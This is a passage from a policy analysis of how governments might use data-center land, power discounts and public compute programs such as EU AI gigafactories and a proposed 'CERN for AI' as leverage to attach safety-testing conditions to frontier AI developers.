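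Trump revoked Biden's order on July 23, 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) says the order would have burdened builders with "pages of DEI and climate requirements." None of the order's ten lease terms concerned diversity. The clean-power rule was a climate requirement, but Trump could have dropped it and kept the terms on security and model evaluation, which would have burdened builders much less.

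His replacement, Executive Order 14318, offers builders more support with fewer conditions. According to the Federal Register's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), the government may support qualifying projects with loans, grants, tax incentives or promises to buy their output. A data center can qualify if it adds more than 100 megawatts of demand or if its main backer commits at least $500 million. The order also shortens environmental reviews and directs the Interior, Energy and Defense departments to make land available. It doesn't require companies to test models, secure their weights or give the government access to them, though it doesn't forbid agencies from negotiating such terms.

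The Energy Department signed no lease under Biden's terms. It missed the order's March 31, 2025, deadline for inviting bids, and in April it only asked companies for their views on 16 possible sites. The Department of Energy's *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025) stated that it "does not constitute a solicitation." The department first invited bids on September 8, for land at Idaho National Laboratory, according to its *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025). Trump had revoked Biden's order nearly seven weeks earlier. No Defense Department lease under those terms is publicly known either, so the terms provide no evidence of what builders would have accepted.

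The April request kept Biden's target of having data centers in operation by the end of 2027, but some earlier terms had already been dropped. The possible lease terms it described covered costs, liabilities and electricity rules. It also asked whether companies might share computing capacity with researchers. At Idaho this became optional. Mondaq reports that applicants could discuss providing computing resources if they wished.

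### What happened at the sites

In July 2025, the department chose Idaho, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River for the first projects. The largest project so far is at another site, Portsmouth in Ohio.

| Site | Chosen builder | Planned data center | Latest public step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | SB Energy, part of the Japanese group SoftBank | 10 GW | OpenAI leased about 8 GW in August 2026 |
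| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield, an investment firm | 1.8 GW | Department announced the partners in July 2026 |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum, an engineering contractor | 1 GW | Lease negotiations began after selection in July 2026 |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | None | – | Department turned down all proposals by August 2026 |

Portsmouth and Paducah both enriched uranium during the Cold War. The Portsmouth campus will occupy both private land and land controlled by the Department of Energy, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Signs 20-Year Lease for 8GW Ohio AI Campus With Nvidia Backing* (2026). The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA, SB Energy Partner for 8 GW AI Data Center Campus* puts the first phase at about 4.25 GW, and Constellation Research's *OpenAI, Nvidia, SB Energy finalize Ohio AI infrastructure deal* reports that the first buildings should be ready from 2028. Even with chips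 no more efficient than those of late 2025, the campus's full 8 GW would support about 7 million H100-equivalents, four times what OpenAI had at the end of that year.

Private investors plan to spend more than $100 billion at Paducah. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) describes 2 GW of new gas-fired generation and up to 2.6 GW of batteries, which the power company NextEra would build. Construction should finish in 2031, too late for a developer that needs compute in 2027, so the site's main attraction is its size and existing connections. The department says the site already has transmission capacity, water and fiber-optic cables.

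Savannah River's data center would start with gas and later use nuclear power, according to World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026). Pounds reported in late August 2026 that the department had received proposals for Oak Ridge but wanted to concentrate on completing and signing the leases at Portsmouth and Paducah. The department gave no other reason and did not rule out a data center at Oak Ridge later. His report suggests that neither lease was final by then, although OpenAI had already signed its own agreement with SB Energy.

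Other agencies have land too. The Air Force invited bids in October 2025 for about 3,100 acres on five bases, and Trump's order also covers the Interior Department, which manages far more land than the Energy Department does.

### What the government asked for

The government's requests at Portsmouth were far from trivial. The Department of Energy (2026) lists several commitments by SB Energy:

- to pay for $4.2 billion of new transmission lines and substations
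- to build 10 GW of generation, 9.2 GW of it from gas, and let the grid use any surplus
- to pay for faster cleanup of the old uranium plant
- to spend $40 million on benefits for nearby communities
- to cut its electricity use or supply backup power in emergencies

The transmission lines alone will cost more than Britain plans to spend on public AI compute by 2030, and more than seven times what a month's delay to a model would cost Anthropic at its third-quarter revenue. A builder will evidently accept expensive conditions for a large enough site.

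But much of this money buys things SB Energy needed, because a 10 GW campus can't run without power plants and lines. The real concession is only the part of the $4.2 billion that SB Energy would otherwise have got other electricity customers to pay. Ohio's regulators had already limited how much it could shift to them in July 2025, when they told the local utility, AEP Ohio, to charge large new data centers for at least 85 percent of the electricity they reserved, even if they used less. Japanese investors are also providing $33.3 billion for the gas plants under a trade agreement, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026), so the site was only one part of a wider bargain between the US and Japanese governments.

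In its announcements, the department says the campus could support research on fusion, quantum computing and national security, but it doesn't say that SB Energy has to reserve any capacity for this research.

### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

The commitments on electricity follow a national pledge that seven companies signed at the White House on March 4, 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) lists them as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. Anthropic, which the Pentagon had blacklisted five days earlier, was not among them, though it had made similar promises of its own in February.

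The EPA (2026), the federal environmental regulator, lists five obligations. Companies must build, bring or buy new power for their data centers, pay for grid upgrades, and pay the rates they negotiate whether or not they use the electricity. They must also hire and train local people and help grid operators during shortages, for example by making backup generators available.

Companies face no fine for breaking the Ratepayer Protection Pledge. Trump's proclamation, published in the Federal Register as *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), declares that the commitments carry out national policy and that seven companies have accepted them, but it provides no inspections or penalties and has the companies negotiate their electricity rates "voluntarily." In July, the White House extended the pledge to utilities, data center developers and states. Boak and Daly (2026), in *Trump expands a voluntary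 pledge to protect consumers from high utility bills*, count 23 governors and at least 187 companies among the signatories, call the pledge nonbinding, and doubt that households will see real savings.

Parts of the pledge can become binding in other ways. If a company agrees to a special rate with a utility and state regulators approve it, the company has to pay that rate. A landlord can also write a promise into a lease. *White House Expands Data Center Ratepayer Pledge* (Patel, 2026) reports that Congress was working on a law with similar aims the same week the pledge was expanded in July.

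The pledge shows that officials can get most frontier developers to agree publicly to a condition when voters care about it. It is less clear that the pledge changed what the companies did. Microsoft had promised in January to pay enough for electricity to keep its data centers from raising other customers' bills, and Anthropic had also made its promise before the pledge. Both companies needed towns to accept their data centers, so public opposition had probably done much to persuade them before Trump asked anyone to sign.

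There is no similar local pressure for safety testing. A data center in Ohio can raise a nearby family's electricity bill, but a dangerous model could harm people anywhere, and moving the data center to Texas would not protect the family from it. A county council therefore has little reason to use its bargaining power to ask for model evaluations when it could ask for jobs, lower bills or quieter cooling fans.

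### The landlord and the developer

In Ohio, the department deals with SB Energy, which will own and operate the campus, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (2026). OpenAI is SB Energy's tenant. At Paducah, Brookfield will operate the data center, and the department's announcement names no AI developer.

This works for conditions on electricity, because the company that builds the power lines can pay for them, but it is a problem for conditions on models. If the department's lease required safety tests, SB Energy could not carry them out, because it has no right to inspect OpenAI's models. Biden's order had the same weakness. It required whoever owned or operated the data center to sign an evaluation agreement, and it explicitly allowed the owner and operator to be different companies.

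The department could require SB Energy to rent only to developers that had signed a testing agreement with the government. Federal contracts often require suppliers to pass conditions on to their subcontractors in this way. SB Energy would probably object, since the rule would reduce the number of possible tenants. Its investors would also care, because a data center is worth less if a failed tenant is hard to replace. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI and Nvidia join forces for new enormous Ohio data center* reports that Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion of obligations connected with OpenAI's lease. The guarantee suggests that investors were already worried about OpenAI's ability to pay for 20 years.

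The government has the most leverage before it chooses a builder, while several companies are competing for the site. Once OpenAI has signed with SB Energy, a new condition would require reopening a contract between two private companies. After construction, the government's main threat would be to end the lease, which would idle a huge data center and anger the community, and might leave the department to finish the cleanup alone. Few officials would do that just because a developer had refused a test. Smaller penalties, such as fines or higher rent, would be more credible.

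A long lease does have the advantage of lasting longer than a grant of GPU-hours. A developer may use up a grant in six months, but OpenAI will depend on Portsmouth for two decades. A testing term in the lease could apply to dozens of models, including ones far more capable than any that exist today. The term would need to refer to standards that officials could update, as Biden's security term did, because nobody in 2026 knows which tests will matter in 2040.

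### Other sites and other authorities

Most data centers stand on private land, so a builder that dislikes federal terms can look there first. In 2024, xAI opened the first part of its Colossus data center in Memphis after 122 days. The company used an empty factory and ran gas turbines while it waited for more grid power. No federal site has been built nearly as fast. Turbines have since become harder to buy, but a company that can make its own electricity needs the government's grid connections much less.

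Developers can also build abroad, as OpenAI plans to do in Abu Dhabi. States and towns compete for projects, as countries do. Trump cited this competition when he urged governors to welcome data centers, saying, "If you don't take all that money, somebody else is going to take it."

The federal government doesn't control everything a builder needs, even on federal land. Kentucky's utility regulators have to approve the agreement to supply power at Paducah. In its 2025 request for information, the department said it expected builders to comply with state and local electricity rules, and state or local agencies often issue the air and water permits. A state could therefore attach its own conditions to a permit or tax break, though a safety condition in one state would mainly encourage builders to choose another.

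A federal site is therefore worth only as much as its advantage over the next best site. That advantage may be large for a project like OpenAI's, because few places in the world can host 8 gigawatts. It is small for a 100-megawatt data center, which could be built in many places.

### Britain's AI Growth Zones

The British government has a similar program that offers more in some places. Since January 2025, it has named AI Growth Zones, areas where it helps data center builders get planning permission and grid connections. It asked applicants for sites that could have at least 500 megawatts of power by 2030. The zones so far include Culham in Oxfordshire, where the UK Atomic Energy Authority has its headquarters, and sites in north-east England, Wales and Scotland.

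In November 2025, the government also promised cheaper electricity for data centers in zones where the grid has spare power, with discounts of up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland. A 500-megawatt data center there, running at full power all year, would use about 4.4 million megawatt-hours and could save up to £105 million ($140 million). That is far more than any ordinary AIRR allocation is worth, but it would cover the loss from only about eight days' delay to a new Anthropic model.

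A government can enforce conditions better with a discount than with planning permission, which is hard to revoke once the data center is built. Officials could suspend the discount in any month that a developer failed to meet its obligations, without closing the data center. The aims published so far concern investment, jobs and energy. They don't require developers to let outsiders test their models, even though Britain's AI Security Institute could do the testing.

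Here too, the data-center builder and the AI developer are different companies. Stargate UK, OpenAI's plan for the north-eastern zone, relied on the British cloud company Nscale to provide the data center. OpenAI put the project on hold in April 2026, citing energy costs and regulation, and signed its lease in Ohio four months later. Britain would have been asking for a safety condition from a developer that could get cheaper power in other countries.

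## Would a program on the scale of a CERN for AI change the balance?

The best-known plan for a "CERN for AI" would spend €30–35 billion on compute over three years. At current prices, that would build data centers with about 0.8 GW of power, less than half of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. A government that offered most of this capacity to a frontier developer could ask for a great deal in return, but the plan's backers want the capacity used for public research. The European Union's nearest equivalent, a program of AI gigafactories, reserves its public computing time mainly for researchers, public bodies and smaller companies, and lets hyperscalers rent space in the gigafactories on looser terms.

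### What people mean by the name

CERN is the particle physics laboratory that European governments founded near Geneva in 1954. Its annual budget is roughly 1.3 billion Swiss francs ($1.6 billion). Building its largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider, cost CERN about 6.5 billion francs ($8 billion at today's exchange rate), including staff. Governments pooled their money because accelerators had become too expensive for universities and then for small countries. CERN can set the terms of access to the collider's data because physicists can't get it anywhere else, whereas a CERN for AI would have to compete with larger private machines.

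The most detailed European proposal comes from a Brussels think tank, the International Center for Future Generations. Its *CERN for AI* recommends a budget of €30–35 billion and makes trustworthy AI the institution's core mission. Researchers would pursue several technical approaches at once, since nobody knows which will work. The think tank, now called the Centre for Future Generations, has since published a blueprint, *Building CERN for AI*, which also presents the project as a way to revive Europe's technology industry. EU countries would form the core, and close partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada could join.

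Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, describes a larger project in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The US government, its allies and the leading Western AI companies would form a partnership to train frontier models at very large shared sites, eventually with about 5 GW of power, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. The allies would include Britain, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia, and the companies could include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia.

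Belfield thinks the F-35 fighter jet program is a better model than CERN, because frontier AI has military uses and the partners would want to keep it from China. Countries that paid more toward the F-35 got more of the technology and earlier deliveries. The program is also notorious for delays and cost overruns. Belfield compares an allied partnership with private and national projects, ranking it first on legitimacy, safety and low risk of misuse, second on security and last on feasibility. The rankings are Belfield's own judgments, offered as a contribution to an unsettled debate.

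The European Commission has compared its gigafactories to a CERN for AI, but some supporters of a CERN for AI object to the comparison. An article in Science|Business, *The European Commission is playing with words*, calls for a single pan-European research center, whereas the gigafactories will be separate commercial sites run by private companies.

### The EU's gigafactories

*Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), which EU governments adopted in January, lets the EU pay up to 17 percent of the cost of a gigafactory's computing equipment, or promise to buy computing time of the same value. The countries involved must at least match the EU's share. A private consortium covers the rest and all the running costs. The EU chose to buy time, so the consortium has to raise the money to build, but it already has one large customer.

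Bidding opened on July 30, 2026, for up to seven AI Gigafactory sites in two sizes. The table combines figures from the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026) and Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). According to Agence Europe, the baseline for the first phase is the 25,000 chips in Europe's best existing AI Factory.

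| | Smaller sites | Larger sites |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| Chips in the first phase | At least 25,000 | Up to 50,000 |
| Chips when complete | At least 75,000 | At least 100,000 |
| EU money per site | Up to €500 million | Up to €1 billion |
| Deadline for bids | February 4, 2027 | December 3, 2026 |

The EU's share would be €5 billion if all seven sites go ahead. National governments would contribute the same amount, and investors are expected to add €20 billion, bringing the total to €30 billion ($34 billion). But the EU has firmly committed only €1 billion. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the other €4 billion depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which governments have yet to agree on.

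The budget also looks small for the seven sites, which would hold at least 600,000 chips. In late 2025 the research firm Bernstein put the full cost of a rack of 72 Nvidia chips, including its share of the building and power equipment, at $5.9 million, or about $82,000 per chip. At that price, 600,000 chips would cost $49 billion. Bidders could close the gap with cheaper chips, existing buildings or more private money, or they could build less than they promise.

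#### Who is bidding

In June 2025 the Commission received 76 expressions of interest, according to Ara's *Móra la Nova competes with 75 rivals to host the AI gigafactory* (2025). In October 2026, after receiving no formal bids, it moved the deadline from November 12 to December 3, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids may mean little, since companies often submit large bids in the last few days. But on November 5 the organizers extended the deadline for the smaller sites again, to February. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) says governments needed time to finish their budget procedures.

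Several groups have announced plans, though none of them is a frontier developer. Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, lists a Spanish site led by Telefónica that would start with 54 megawatts and could grow to 179. A French group led by the cloud company Scaleway wants 200 megawatts and the equivalent of 288,000 H100s. Germany has competing bidders, and Romania has a consortium without a clear industrial leader. The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026) reports that Portugal's bid centers on the port of Sines, with up to €200 million of public money that the EU would match. In November, Nokia, Telia, Verda, Nscale and Skeleton announced a Nordic and Baltic bid, according to Stan's *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (2026).

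#### Conditions on the computing time

The EU and the national governments will get computing time in proportion to what they pay. If the public share is 34 percent, they will control about 200,000 of the 600,000 chips, or roughly 490,000 H100-equivalents if the chips match Nvidia's Blackwell. That is more than a quarter of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025, but dozens of agencies and thousands of users will share it.

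The regulation makes the EU's computing time free for public bodies, smaller companies' own innovation projects and EU-funded research. The EU may also hold a competition for free time to develop open frontier models, which the winners would have to make widely available. The gigafactory rules don't require tests of models for dangerous abilities, but the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, covers large models wherever developers train them.

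Frontier developers are more likely to be customers for the private two-thirds. The tender lets hyperscalers and other global companies act as "anchor customers," whose long contracts make a site profitable. According to Open Future, services these companies provide from the site "may not be subject to the overall conditions of sovereignty." The largest companies would therefore face fewer conditions than a local startup using free hours.

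Public officials do have one power over such deals. At each site, a body representing the Commission and the paying governments must approve any access agreement with a foreign company that might threaten the EU's strategic interests or security. It could refuse access to OpenAI or Microsoft without safety commitments, if it could justify those commitments on strategic or security grounds. But a consortium that needed an anchor customer to repay its loans would press the officials to approve the deal.

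### What it would cost to match OpenAI

Estimates of the cost of a 1 GW data center vary widely. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports $35 billion from Bernstein and $50–60 billion from Nvidia. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports a more recent estimate from Young Liu, chairman of Foxconn, which assembles Nvidia's servers. He expects a gigawatt of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips to cost up to $47 billion, including about $32 billion for the server racks. Electricity adds $1.3 billion a year.

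The next table uses Liu's figures. OpenAI has forecast "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027, and Epoch AI uses 12 GW as an example. The table assumes that the owner replaces all the servers once, after five years, at the same price.

| | OpenAI's capacity, end of 2025 | OpenAI's forecast for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 1.9 GW | 12 GW |
| Construction, including servers | $89 billion | $564 billion |
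| New servers after five years | $62 billion | $388 billion |
| Electricity for ten years | $25 billion | $156 billion |
| Ten-year total | $176 billion | $1.1 trillion |

Construction would cost $67–114 billion for the first facility and $420–720 billion for the second, based on the lowest and highest estimates of cost per gigawatt. These figures exclude staff costs.

Here is how many gigawatts each proposal's money would pay for at $47 billion per gigawatt, with CERN's own costs for comparison. The cost of CERN's proposed next collider comes from Briefly's *What a $1-billion pledge means for CERN's ambitious supercollider plans*.

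| Budget | Amount | Power it would build |
|---|---|---|
| CERN, one year | $1.6 billion | 0.03 GW |
| Large Hadron Collider | $8 billion | 0.2 GW |
| CERN's proposed next collider | $19 billion | 0.4 GW |
| EU gigafactories, public money | $11 billion | 0.2 GW |
| EU gigafactories, all money | $34 billion | 0.7 GW |
| Centre for Future Generations' plan | $34–40 billion | 0.7–0.8 GW |
| Belfield's partnership | About $235 billion | 5 GW |

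The think tank's plan would cost more than four Large Hadron Colliders, yet it would provide about 40 percent of the power OpenAI had in 2025 and 6 or 7 percent of what the company forecasts for 2027. Belfield's cost figure is the price of 5 GW.

### Supplying frontier developers

A program on this scale could persuade developers to accept more costly conditions than smaller programs could. With chips as efficient as those of late 2025, the think tank's budget would provide about 700,000 H100-equivalents, which would cost about $12.6 billion a year to rent at the rate OpenAI paid in 2025. A developer that received all of this compute would have reason to accept conditions costing up to that amount, more than 20 times what a month's delay to a new model would cost Anthropic. Even if five developers shared it equally, each would get compute worth about $2.5 billion a year.

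The program would have to keep adding capacity to preserve this influence. Supplying a tenth of OpenAI's power at the end of 2025 would have taken 0.19 GW and cost $9 billion. If the company reaches 12 GW, a tenth will cost $56 billion.

Politics may be a bigger obstacle than money. European governments would have to explain why they had spent €35 billion on a research institution and then given its machines to American companies. Scientists and European startups would object.

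Belfield's partnership avoids this problem by including the companies, which would help pay for the shared sites and have a say in running them. Governments would gain influence over the most capable models from inside the project. In 2024, Belfield argued that spending hundreds of billions on a cluster would mean "betting the company" even for the largest firms, which would give them a reason to share the cost. Amazon alone now expects to spend $220 billion in 2026, and OpenAI has leased about 8 GW at a single site in Ohio. Companies that can build at this scale on their own have less reason to join, unless a financial crisis or a new law changes their position.

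### Backing a public competitor

A government could also influence private developers by competing with them, either by training its own frontier model or by paying a public body to do it. If the public model were good and had passed rigorous safety tests, customers could ask why private models had not passed such tests.

In *An Alternative to Regulation*, Vincent, Bau and colleagues (2023) argue for "public AI", meaning models that public bodies fund and govern. Such a model could be a public option, like a state-run bank that competes with private ones. Outside researchers could study how it works internally, which companies seldom allow, and what officials learned from building it would help them regulate other models. It could also set a minimum standard of service that private developers would have to beat. But Vincent and colleagues warn that a public model risks irrelevance if it can't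 compete with private ones.

A public competitor would not need as much compute as OpenAI if it served fewer users. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to running finished models, leaving the equivalent of about 0.95 GW for everything else. Building that much capacity would cost around $45 billion, only a little more than the think tank proposes. With 700,000 H100-equivalents running at 40 percent of their top speed, the institution could repeat xAI's Grok 4 training run in about three weeks, or complete one ten times as large in seven months.

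That would have been enough for a serious attempt at a frontier model in 2025. By 2027, half of 12 GW would be 6 GW, which would cost over $280 billion. A public developer with a tenth of that would have to be much more efficient than OpenAI, or settle for a model somewhat behind the best. It would also need more chips if the model became popular. A public model that only researchers used would put little commercial pressure on Anthropic, though it could be valuable to science.

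### Supplying developers just behind the frontier

The cheapest route is to support a company that might catch up, and Mistral is the obvious European candidate. In 2025 it announced a data center near Paris that would start with 18,000 Nvidia chips. The EU's 17 percent of a large gigafactory would be about 17,000 chips, so giving Mistral that share would roughly double what it planned. Adding the national government's share would give Mistral nearly three times the planned number.

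Allocations of this size could support strict conditions on testing or security, much as India and South Korea used compute to influence what their startups built. The EU could attach such conditions to its competition for open frontier models without changing the law, since EuroHPC's governing board sets the terms for using the EU's computing hours.

To bring a company to the frontier, though, the EU would probably have to give it more than a share of one site. A whole gigafactory with 100,000 Blackwell chips could repeat Grok 4's training run in about two months, but a run ten times larger would take 20 months. Finishing it in seven months would take almost three such sites, each costing around $8 billion at Bernstein's price per chip, and would leave little for other European companies. The EU would have to favor one company, which is difficult when at least seven countries expect to host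 a site and each wants to help its own companies.

If the company succeeded, it could probably raise private money and refuse further conditions, as Sarvam now can in India. The EU would then have paid to create another frontier developer that it had little influence over, unless it had taken shares or set conditions that outlasted the grant.

### Objections to building on this scale

European procurement is slow. The Commission announced its gigafactory fund in February 2025 and planned to choose the winners in early 2027. The sites then have up to 18 months to start operating, so most will open in 2028 at the earliest, more than three years after the announcement. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the largest private sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. The Portugal Brief reports that Markus Kemper of the Luso-German Chamber of Commerce said German investors interested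 in the Sines project were worried about bureaucracy. Buying computing time from private builders should save some time because the state doesn't have to manage construction. EuroHPC can also negotiate chip contracts that all the consortia may use. But the repeated deadline extensions happened under this faster model.

Staffing a public laboratory may be harder than building it. Epoch AI recounts how Mark Zuckerberg hand-delivered soup to researchers he wanted for Meta, along with offers of enormous pay. A laboratory with civil-service salaries could not match those offers. The usual reply is that many scientists would accept less money for research freedom, a public mission and plenty of compute. The project could also afford higher salaries, since paying 1,000 researchers $1 million a year each would take less than a tenth of the think tank's annual budget for the project. But governments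 would have to exempt the institution from their normal pay rules, which voters might resent.

The chips would still come from America. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) raises this as a weakness of the gigafactory program, and the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies. The US government could delay those exports or attach its own conditions, as it has in the Gulf. An American developer angered by a European condition could ask Washington for help. The European AI Forum's *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), a letter on behalf of more than 3,000 AI companies, urges officials to protect European sovereignty when they choose the winners. Europe has some bargaining power because the Dutch company ASML makes machines that every advanced chip factory needs.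 Belfield suggests that allies could use such resources to win a place in an American-led project, but doubts that they could manage well without the United States, especially those in East Asia that rely on it for defense.

Chips also age quickly. Epoch AI finds that they become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, so after five years the same money buys nearly four times as much computing. A government that spends its whole budget at once will own an outdated machine before the end of the decade. The EU's program limits this risk by holding back most of its money for a second phase, and the private consortium bears part of the loss in the equipment's value. A three-year budget like the think tank's would need renewing almost as soon as it ran out. But frontier developers keep adding capacity while a government waits to buy.

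The most serious objection is that a large public project could speed up a dangerous race. It would give companies another rival to outrun, and support for Mistral would add one more developer trying to reach the frontier. Other countries might also see a national project as a threat and start their own. Belfield shares this worry about national projects and argues that an allied one would be safer, because several democracies would share control and could slow down if they had a clear lead. This depends on bringing in the leading companies. If OpenAI and Google stayed outside, the allied project would be one more competitor with a very large budget. Officials could reduce the pressure by promising to release no model until it passed independent tests, but that promise would be hard to keep once they had spent tens of billions of dollars and fallen behind.

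The purpose of all this capacity is also in question. When the Commission announced the program, Kimmo Koski, who runs Finland's national computing center, said that the EU should first think about what impact the extra compute could have and make the most of existing machines, according to Research Professional News' *‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step* (2025). His center hosts LUMI, one of those machines, so he has an interest in the answer. But his concern is relevant to leverage, because without a plan for which developers to influence and what to ask of them, a larger program would mostly provide more free computing.

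### A smaller laboratory for safety research

A public laboratory could improve AI safety without any power over companies. It could study why models deceive people, develop better tests or find ways to detect when a model has learned something dangerous, then publish the results openly. The Centre for Future Generations thinks RAISE, an EU program to support AI in science, could become the research part of its proposed CERN for AI if officials design it well.

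Such a laboratory would need far less compute than a frontier developer. Ten thousand modern chips would cost about $0.8 billion at Bernstein's price, half of what CERN spends in a year. They would provide more than four times the capacity of Isambard-AI, Britain's largest public AI machine, which is enough to train many small models for experiments, or to run and modify large open ones. The laboratory would also add less to the AI race, because it would not need to release a product or beat other developers' benchmark scores. However, some safety research makes models more capable.

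A CERN for AI would have trouble studying the most capable models, because their developers keep the weights secret. Some dangerous behavior may appear only in those models. Researchers could work with the best open models, which are some months behind, or ask companies for access. A public laboratory with excellent researchers and strong security might persuade a developer to deliver a model, as OpenAI did at Los Alamos, because its findings would help the developer. But the developer could end the arrangement if those findings became inconvenient.
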